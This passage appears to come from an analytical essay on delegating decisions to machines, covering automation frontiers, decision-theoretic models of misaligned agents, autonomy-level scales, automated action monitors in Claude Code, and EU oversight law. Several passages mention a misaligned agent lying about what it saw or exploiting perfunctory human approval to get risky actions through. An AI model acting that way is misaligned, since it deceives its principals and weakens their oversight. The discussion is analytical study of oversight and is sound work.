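Before engineers set a threshold for single cases, managers usually have to choose which kinds of decision to consider for automation. *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) maps decisions by predictability, or how much better than chance the best current systems perform, and by cost per error. The map draws on 25 years of building prediction systems in finance, healthcare, education and sports.

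The more serious a decision's errors, the more predictable it must be before a machine should make it. On a graph of predictability against the seriousness of errors, an upward-sloping line called the automation frontier separates decisions for machines from decisions for people. A coin toss has no predictability, long-term investing has little, spam filtering and credit card fraud detection have more, and driving has a lot because its physics is well understood. In 2016 Dhar put high-frequency trading and online advertising on the machines' side of the frontier. Dhar put diabetes prediction on the people's side because a patient whose case was missed could lose a limb, and a false alarm could lead to needless drugs or tests.

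A decision's place on the map changes when better data and algorithms make it more predictable, or when new regulation raises the cost of an error or limits on liability lower that cost. According to Acronym's newsletter *BTS*, Dhar redraws the map as a "trust heatmap" in his 2025 book *Thinking with Machines* and suggests that 2025 may turn out to be an inflection point for driverless cars. Waymo's record since then supports moving its service further towards the machines' side of the map, at least in the cities where it drives.

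The version of Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer gives a formula for the frontier, which Dhar doesn't provide. If a review costs $20 and the reviewer is right 98% of the time, the machine needs to be 88% accurate when an error costs $200 and 96% accurate when it costs $1,000. The required accuracy never exceeds 98%, however much an error costs, because at 98% the machine is as accurate as the reviewer.

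This shows a weakness in the map, which compares machines with chance when managers need to compare them with people. Dhar notes that people typically do no better than chance at long-term investing. Because a pension fund's losses can be large, a manager following the map would leave the decision to people, even though they are no better at it than the machine. Dhar's best argument for keeping people in such cases is that in new situations they can use common sense, while nobody knows what the machine will do. That argument is strong for driving or medicine but weaker for investing, where an unprecedented crisis may leave experts guessing as well.

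Tomašev and colleagues break the problem down further into features of the task, three of which are particularly useful because they change the terms in the formulas.

Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so it hardly matters whether the prover is trustworthy. Open-ended research is hard to check, so whoever delegates it must either trust the delegate or pay for laborious supervision. Tomašev and colleagues add that for high-stakes tasks, the cost of supervision may make it cheaper to use a person.

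Reversibility affects the cost of an error. Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. When errors can also be detected, the threshold for letting the machine act alone can change a great deal. Suppose an automatic check finds 90% of all wrong decisions by the next morning, whoever made them, and reversing one then costs $50, while a mistake that escapes the check still costs $1,000. The average cost of a mistake falls to $145, and with the same $20 review, the machine may act alone with a chance of error of up to about 16% instead of 4%. A bank can sometimes create these conditions, for example by holding payments overnight.

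Subjectivity is the extent to which success depends on preference instead of fact. Designing an attractive logo has no error rate until someone says what they like, so Chow's rule cannot be applied before then. Tomašev and colleagues expect such tasks to need a person who specifies what is valuable and gives repeated feedback. Horvitz's threshold fits these tasks better than Chow's rule because it depends on the chance that the user will want the result.

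### Accuracy, misalignment and reach

All these rules assume that the machine is trying to give the answer its user wants, and they differ only in how they handle its mistakes. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They point out that people routinely delegate to others with somewhat different aims, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay, because the adviser's competence outweighs the difference. Their framework weighs an agent's accuracy, its misalignment and its reach, meaning the range of options and situations open to it.

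In their example, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth (−5 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 2 on average, so without help she should open it. She could also let Bob decide. Bob first looks into another box and learns one value that Alice's box does not hold, which leaves two possibilities.

Bob is better informed, but he doesn't value the contents exactly as Alice does. Half the time he gets 4 more than she does from opening the box, and half the time he gets 3 less. He opens it when he expects to gain by his own measure.

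| Value ruled out | Average value to Alice of opening | Aligned Bob | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1.0 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |

Each row is equally likely. A Bob who shared Alice's values would earn her (5.5 + 1.5 + 0) / 3 = 2.33. With the bonus of 4, he always opens the box and earns her 2.00, no more than she would get without him. With the penalty of 3, he is too cautious and earns her 1.83. The average for the misaligned Bob is 1.92, so Alice should decide for herself, even though he knows more than she does. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a score that subtracts gains from losses. (One of their printed totals doesn't match their own table, but correcting it leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

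The example also shows that misalignment does harm only when it changes a choice. If Bob's bonus were less than 1, or his penalty less than 1.5, he would open the same boxes as an aligned agent, and Alice would get the full 2.33. Alice also doesn't need to be certain that Bob shares her values. If she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that he shares them fully, and otherwise expects the misaligned Bob of the example, delegating is worth more than 2.00 on average.

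Alice might do better still by asking Bob what he saw and making the choice herself. That would earn her 2.33 whatever his preferences, provided he told the truth. If Bob always wants the box open, though, he has a reason to lie when he has ruled out the 8.

Reach works differently, because a capable agent may get opportunities that its principal never would. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same information and values, but Alice can use only three boxes, which give her an average of 0.67 per decision if she opens only the worthwhile ones. Bob can use two more, both good, which raises his average to 1.90. Alice therefore gains from delegating if Bob's fee is less than 1.23 per decision. But reach can also add worse options. An agent with access to a bank's payment system can find better rates overnight, but it can also send money to places a clerk couldn't.

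So far Alice has been handing over one known kind of decision. Herrmann and colleagues also ask when she should be willing to hand over any decision at all, whatever it turned out to be. If the two share the same values, a result by Dorst and others (2021) gives the answer. She must totally trust the agent, which means that for every quantity X and every number t,

Alice's expectation of X, given that the agent expects at least t, is at least t

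For example, if the agent expects a house to sell for at least $300,000, learning this must lead Alice to expect at least $300,000 too. Herrmann and colleagues prove a stricter condition for cases where Alice and the agent may have different values. If Alice prefers one act to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

For example, suppose Alice can let Bob decide whether to take a bet on rain. She thinks rain has a 50% chance. Bob's forecasts are far too cautious, since he gives 60% whenever it is going to rain and 40% whenever it isn't, and Alice knows this. Someone will offer a bet that pays $1 − x if it rains and loses $x if it doesn't. Bob always accepts when x is below 40 cents and always refuses when x is above 60 cents, just as Alice would. When x is between 40 and 60 cents, he bets only if it is going to rain. Letting Bob decide therefore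 never leaves Alice worse off than deciding herself, and sometimes leaves her better off.

Suppose someone offers the bet with x at 90 cents, but only on days when Bob forecasts 60%. Alice knows it always rains on those days, so she would accept and make 10 cents each time. Bob thinks the chance is only 60%, so he would refuse. The general proof works the same way. Wherever Alice and the agent disagree about two acts, someone can construct a decision that depends only on that disagreement, and Alice would do better to make that decision herself.

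The condition matters less when software makes only one kind of decision. No bank needs agreement about bets on rain to let software approve car loans. The condition matters more for general-purpose agents with broad instructions, because their users don't know in advance what decisions will come up. Each extension of an agent's authority adds decisions in which a difference in values or beliefs could matter, so a good record on car loans is weak evidence for letting the same agent renegotiate the debts of struggling businesses.

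Herrmann and colleagues propose a rule for cases between one known kind of decision and all possible decisions. Alice should delegate if the agent's choices, averaged over the decisions it is likely to face, are worth more to her than her own choices, averaged over the decisions she is likely to face. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties always maximise expected value, though they accept that this is rarely true of people or AI systems. They argue that delegation can only be harder with agents whose aims are inconsistent or obscure. That is plausible, but their theorems don't prove it.

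### Unknown stakes and error rates

Each of these rules requires putting a number on the stakes. A bank can estimate its loss from a bad loan, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, who may lose a house. If the bank counts only its own lost profit, the software will refuse applicants it would have sent to a clerk had the bank counted their losses too. The formula can't settle whose losses should count. It also treats mistakes as separate, so 1,000 errors count as 1,000 times as bad as one, although a flaw in shared software could cause enough bad loans at once to ruin the bank.

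The rules also depend on error rates, and an organisation can easily measure the wrong one. Azevedo (2026) describes this problem in *Minimal Oversight* and calls it masking. Suppose a machine is right in two thirds of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of its mistakes, so that the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who looks only at finished work will put the machine's error rate at 10% when it is 33%. If she then removes the reviewer, mistakes will more than triple. Azevedo tests his wider theory mainly in simulations, but masking follows from arithmetic.

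Where mistakes do little harm, an organisation can learn the error rates by trial and error. Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who repeatedly chooses between deciding and delegating, tracks the results, and gradually settles on whichever works better. They accept that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise, since a principal can't let disasters recur in order to learn from them.

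A bank that already uses software can avoid masking by recording each of the software's answers before a clerk changes it. It should also send clerks a random sample of the applications that the software would have decided alone, without showing them its answer. Otherwise clerks would review only the cases where the software had low confidence, and would miss its high-confidence errors. Checking 5% of the 700 easy applications in the earlier example would take 35 reviews and add $700 to the total cost of $19,000.

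## Scales of machine autonomy

Chow's rule and similar rules are used to decide whether a human or a machine should handle a single case. A bank also needs to describe how it divides work between staff and software in general, such as whether the software may act before a clerk reviews its choice. Engineers use numbered scales for this, running from full human control to full machine control.

### The ten levels of automation

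The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how an operator on the surface and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and no robot could yet work there alone. In one system of the time, an operator taught an arm to unscrew a nut, and the computer then repeated the movement until low resistance indicated that the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick.

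Sheridan and Verplank's original table took up three pages, and most writers cite a shorter version:

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Deciding and acting |
| 2 | Lists the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or ignoring it, and acting |
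| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person objects in time | Objecting |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, then reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, then reports if its own rules call for it | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

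The lending software described earlier was at level 4 or 5 while a clerk had to sign each loan. It moved to level 6 when its choices took effect at the end of the day unless she objected, and to level 7 or higher when no clerk saw the application.

If the clerk doesn't respond, the software waits at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6. Suppose it recommends 1,000 loans, of which 50 are bad, and the clerk has time to read 800. She catches every bad loan she reads, and the 200 she doesn't reach are typical of the rest. At level 5, those 200 applicants wait, including about 190 who would have repaid. At level 6, all 200 get their money, including about ten who won't repay. The clerk's lack of time therefore harms applicants at level 5 and the bank at level 6. If she approves everything without reading it, the two levels produce the same loans.

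In the original 1978 wording of level 6, the person had plenty of time to stop the action. The version that became standard in 2000 allows only a restricted time to object, which could be a whole day for a clerk or two seconds for a pilot.

Above level 6, the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out. This affects control too, because a manager can't reverse a loan she doesn't know about.

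### Separate levels for separate parts of the work

A single autonomy level can hide large differences within one system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published in 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and give each part its own level. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, software did much of the analysis by scoring every mammogram, while radiologists still made the decisions.

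The ten levels fit decisions best, so the other parts need different descriptions. At a low level of automation in information gathering, software might highlight the important items on a screen and leave the rest visible. At a high level, it removes the rest. Removing items can influence a decision even if the decision itself is not automated, as when a debt is missing from the clerk's screen.

In the method Parasuraman and colleagues propose, a designer first picks a level of automation for each part of the work and asks how it would change the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, willingness to question the machine, and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and adjusts the levels until they satisfy both sets of criteria. The result may be a range of acceptable levels instead of a single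 one.

They used this method to recommend high levels of automation in air traffic control for gathering and analysing information, but low levels for risky decisions. They made an exception for emergencies in which nobody could respond in time. For example, a pilot with two seconds to avoid hitting the ground would have little time to approve a machine's action.

Their method improves on Fitts's list because it accounts for how automation changes the operator's work. But its main criteria assume that an operator remains. They are less useful for deciding whether to remove the operator altogether, because that would leave no one whose workload or skill could suffer.

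### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, a professional body for engineers, publishes the most widely used scale for vehicles, known as SAE J3016. Its levels specify who must respond when something goes wrong:

| Level | What the car does | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
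| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The car, until it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The car, which must reach a safe stop without help |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | The car |

The duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the car between levels 2 and 3, but at level 3 the driver must still be ready to take back control. If the car gives ten seconds' warning at 60 miles per hour, it travels about 270 metres before the driver, who may have been reading, has to be in control. Level 4 removes this handover. Waymo's service is at level 4 rather than level 5 because its cars drive without a human driver only in certain areas and conditions.

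A car's level reflects the role that the manufacturer designed for the driver, not how well the car drives. Tesla's supervised system can steer through ordinary city streets but is at level 2, because the driver must watch throughout. A car that drives itself only in slow motorway traffic can be at level 3. A manufacturer could therefore give a poor system a high level by telling drivers to stop watching.

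Driving also shows why regulators like levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, cites the SAE scale as evidence that levels can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice where safety is critical. A legislator can write one rule for cars whose drivers must watch the road and another for cars whose passengers may sleep, without describing the software in either.

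### Objections to levels

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, argued in 2011 that levels of autonomy focus attention on what the machine does by itself. People and machines working together depend on each other throughout a task, and a machine that does more alone may be harder to follow and correct. They also objected to ranking autonomy on a single scale where each higher level counts as an improvement. They proposed that designers start with what people and machines need from each other, such as a person's ability to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it.

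Suppose two banks use lending software at level 5. One bank's software shows the clerk which debts led to its recommendation and lets her correct a wrong income figure. The other bank's software shows only "approve" or "refuse". The clerks have the same authority, but only the clerk who can see the reasons is in a good position to use it. A year after Johnson's criticism, an advisory board to the US Department of Defense recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy and adopt a different framework.

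Levels of autonomy can also describe the person's role. The SAE scale specifies the driver's duties, and most of Sheridan and Verplank's levels specify what the person can do or find out. Johnson's point is stronger as a criticism that levels leave out how well the person and the machine communicate, which can matter more than the level.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning object to using levels of automation for prediction. Laboratory studies had suggested that raising the level involves a trade-off. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels. While the computer worked normally, they performed best when it carried out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered better if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Performance was also worse when people and the computer drew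 up options jointly than when either did so alone.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping with its failures. This harm was greatest when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information.

Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They concluded that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work, and questioned whether designers should use levels at all. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of their prediction. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has defended levels as a practical tool, because designers have to decide which parts of a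 task the machine will do and levels give them a way to state that choice.

Endsley successfully defends levels as descriptions, but not the predictions. Neither side has strong evidence about whether those predictions hold in real plants. Professional operators are few, so studies with them are usually small and can miss a real effect. Laboratory experiments can recruit more people, but someone who learned the task that morning may respond to automation differently from an operator with 20 years' experience. A plant's managers would learn more by having their own operators practise with the new system, including when it fails, than by looking up its level of automation.

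### Five roles for the users of AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define each level by the role left to the user. They imagine a user asking an agent, which has the same model and tools at every level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
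|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and directs the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, shares the work with the user, and lets the user take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks for the user's views on the plan and sources |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, stopping only for obstacles such as a missing password or for approval of important actions |
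| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report, while the user can only read its log or switch it off |

At level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it, and an inattentive user will confirm almost anything. Feng and colleagues worry that approval will become a formality at this level, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

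They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for agents in a closed environment and for work that a user's involvement would make worse. Experiments reported by Vaccaro and colleagues support the second exception, since people working with an AI that was better than them at the task did worse on average than the AI alone.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with access to a company's bank account has more agency, even if it consults the user often. A company that considered only autonomy would supervise the agent with the calculator more closely than the one with the bank account.

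Similar words have different meanings in other AI scales. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale by Morris and others (2023) in which level 2 is "AI as a consultant", meaning the machine gives advice when a person asks. In Feng's scale, the user is the consultant and the machine leads the work.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI model writes and runs software. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They could instead switch to full automatic approval and interrupt if they saw something wrong.

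Most turns, or uninterrupted stretches of work, were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which Anthropic took as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than users gave them.

That inference is plausible but goes a little beyond the data, because a long turn may mean the agent is doing harder work or only that it is slow. Anthropic also cites METR's much longer 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, but notes that the two measures are not directly comparable.

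Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary, or from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

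The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful watching than it seems. Users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt to change anything, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if users paid no more attention than before. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who had bad experiences may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

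On 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A separate automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The company argued that manual approval had often become a habit, because users approved 97% of requests. It also tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing one request with a plainly dangerous command. The participants stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check blocked 89%. The participants had less to lose than users working on their own projects, and the company that ran the comparison sells the tool, but neither fact is likely to explain the whole gap.

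Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale doesn't fit this arrangement well because it describes one person and one computer, with no place for a computer that supervises another. Most actions now go ahead without a person's approval, which puts them above level 5, but they still need another machine's approval.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied a scale to its own research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of that work AI does. The index uses levels from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than 60 tasks involved in building AI systems. (O*NET is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks.)

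| Level | Name | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | None |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional help with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the choices and joins the pieces together |
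| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

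"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. A research leader usually chooses the goals, but at level 4 a person makes the request and approves the result. Claude could lead every task in this sense while people still decided what Anthropic should build.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or mistake a confident progress report for a finished job. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Human raters would also find it hard to distinguish level 3 from level 4, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The rise since February is more convincing than the exact figure, because a rater who is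 consistently too generous would inflate the figures for both months. Only a large change in the records or the rating could by itself produce a rise from 1% to 26%.

The level of autonomy also depends on whether one looks at whole tasks or single actions. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another automated system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people after the fact. So a researcher may approve a finished piece of work without approving any of the thousands of actions that produced it.

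A machine's share of the work can also differ from its share of the progress. If Claude writes nine pieces of code and a researcher chooses the experiment they are for, Claude has done nine of the ten tasks, but the researcher's choice may determine whether the code was useful. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

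Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Levels as grants of authority

A level number means little without the name of its scale. Level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale is a computer that only makes a recommendation, while on the SAE scale it is a car that drives itself with nobody ready to take over. On Feng's scale, it is an agent that stops to get approval for important actions, and on Epoch AI's, one that does most of a task under supervision.

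Once everyone has agreed on a scale, a level can briefly specify what a machine may do. A bank's policy could put its software at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 for loans under $5,000, level 5 for loans up to $50,000, and level 4 above that. Clerks would know when they had to act, and an auditor could check whether the software had ever issued a large loan without approval.

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would do something similar for agents. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with given tools in a given setting. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new setting, the certificate would need renewal.

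The test that Feng and colleagues suggest partly measures ability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The agent first tries a set of tasks without help, and testers rate it at level 5 if it succeeds often enough. If it doesn't, the testers gradually involve a user until it does, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that often fails would therefore get a lower level than one that succeeds, even if neither ever asks for help and both act equally freely. For a safety certificate, it would be better to record what the agent does without permission, including when it is failing.

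Even an accurate certificate would not show that the permitted level of autonomy was appropriate. The TrustX framework calls for stricter controls at higher levels, which is sensible for otherwise similar systems, but the level alone is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic had Claude rate the actions of customers' agents from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The contrast is easy to believe, although the scores are an AI's estimates and some of the actions may have been simulations.

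To justify level 6 for small loans, the bank needs evidence beyond the level number itself. It has to know how often the software is wrong, what its mistakes cost, whether the law allows the arrangement, and whether a clerk who can object before the end of the day will notice which loans to object to.

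## Human oversight as a condition

Many lawmakers and philosophers hold that a machine may take over a decision only while people keep effective control of it, however good the machine's record. A bank that lets a clerk object to its software's choices keeps a person in control formally, but perhaps not effectively. Requiring human control can reduce accuracy, because people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so supporters of this condition need reasons other than performance.

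Those who make human oversight a condition argue that a person can catch failures that nobody tested for, and can answer for the outcome. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers design AI agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so they cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, let alone test it. But a person who controls the machine only in name cannot catch its failures or fairly be blamed for them.

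### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered a definition that also covers civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors when a neighbour needs help fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions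 on the machine and the people around it.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test for this, which comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is what the system would do if things were different. In one example, an image classifier correctly told wolves from huskies, but someone noticed that it was relying on the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

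The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the event. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

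Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching, if it tracks the right reasons and the right person understands it. Being in the loop also does not guarantee control, because someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on has too little information to control anything.

### One refused loan

A refused loan shows how the conditions work. A bank lets software decide small loans alone, and the software refuses a translator who has earned a steady income from freelance work for six years. The bank's reasons for refusing a loan are that the applicant probably can't repay it or that the law forbids it, and neither applies to her.

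To test tracking, the bank can rerun her application with the same income coming from an employer. If the software now approves her, it is responding to where her income comes from, not to her ability to repay. It may still have an excellent record, because most applicants have employers, so the mistake rarely matters.

Tracing may also fail, because it requires at least one person who both understands the software and feels responsible for its use. The supplier's engineers know that the software was trained on data about people with salaries, but they assume that the bank sends everyone else to a clerk. The bank's head of lending knows that she answers for refusals, but she believes the software can handle any applicant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

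The bank can close the gap without having a clerk read every file. The supplier can explain the software's limits, and the head of lending can test the software before she relies on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to make such checks and designers a duty to make them possible. The bank can also keep freelancers' applications away from the software, just as a city can give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars can't cope with cyclists.

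Their account leaves two large questions open. The first is whose reasons are relevant. A banker who thinks only of repayment and a legislator who thinks of fair access to credit could both accept the definition but disagree about whether this software meets it. The second is whether the system acts rightly, since a system can be under control and still do wrong. If the bank deliberately used the software to keep out freelancers, the software would track the bank's reasons very well.

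Even so, the bank can use the two conditions to decide what evidence to collect, which it cannot do with the phrase "human in the loop". The conditions also explain why the gap would remain even if the bank had to pay for every wrongful refusal, whoever was at fault. The translator would get compensation, but there might still be no one she could fairly blame, and no one with the knowledge and motive to prevent the next case.

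### The law in the European Union

European law requires some human control over automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

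Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to avoid it by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a signature alone is not enough. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. However, an outsider will find it hard to prove that a clerk's review was only a gesture, since the file looks the same either way.

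The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how scoring worked, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

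The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all applications for consumer loans. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, held that only the lender made a decision. On that view, no organisation would have both made the decision about the woman and known how the score worked.

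The ruling fits Moor's broad sense of deciding, because it places the decision where someone or something weighed the case. The majority in *Pintarich* took the opposite approach and required a human mental process. But the ruling does not define "strongly", so a lender that refuses 60% of applicants with poor scores, after a clerk has read each file, can't be sure whether it applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A separate article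 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not yet apply to lenders. Its duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments on 29 June that came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. They delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

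Those amendments did not change Article 22. A separate proposal would change the GDPR. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on that proposal on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, so Article 22 still applied unchanged in late October.

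The European Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. If the final law keeps that wording, a bank could no longer lose a case merely because its clerks could have read the application. Applicants would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, and that right would then be their main protection.

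### Lessons from administrative law

European rules are based on the assumption that the person in charge understands the system well enough to correct it. American administrative law has long dealt with overseers who know less than those they oversee. Congress creates agencies because it lacks their expertise, and the judges who review the agencies' decisions lack it too. Agencies may also drift from their public purpose, for example by serving the industry they regulate. Caputo sees the same combination of superior knowledge and uncertain aims in advanced AI.

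Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but most of his lessons apply to other delegation as well. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. By analogy, people should delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes and identify some matters that an AI may not settle alone. Agencies must also tell the public what they plan to do and consider the comments they receive, which brings in local knowledge and makes their rules more legitimate. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider human views in the same way.

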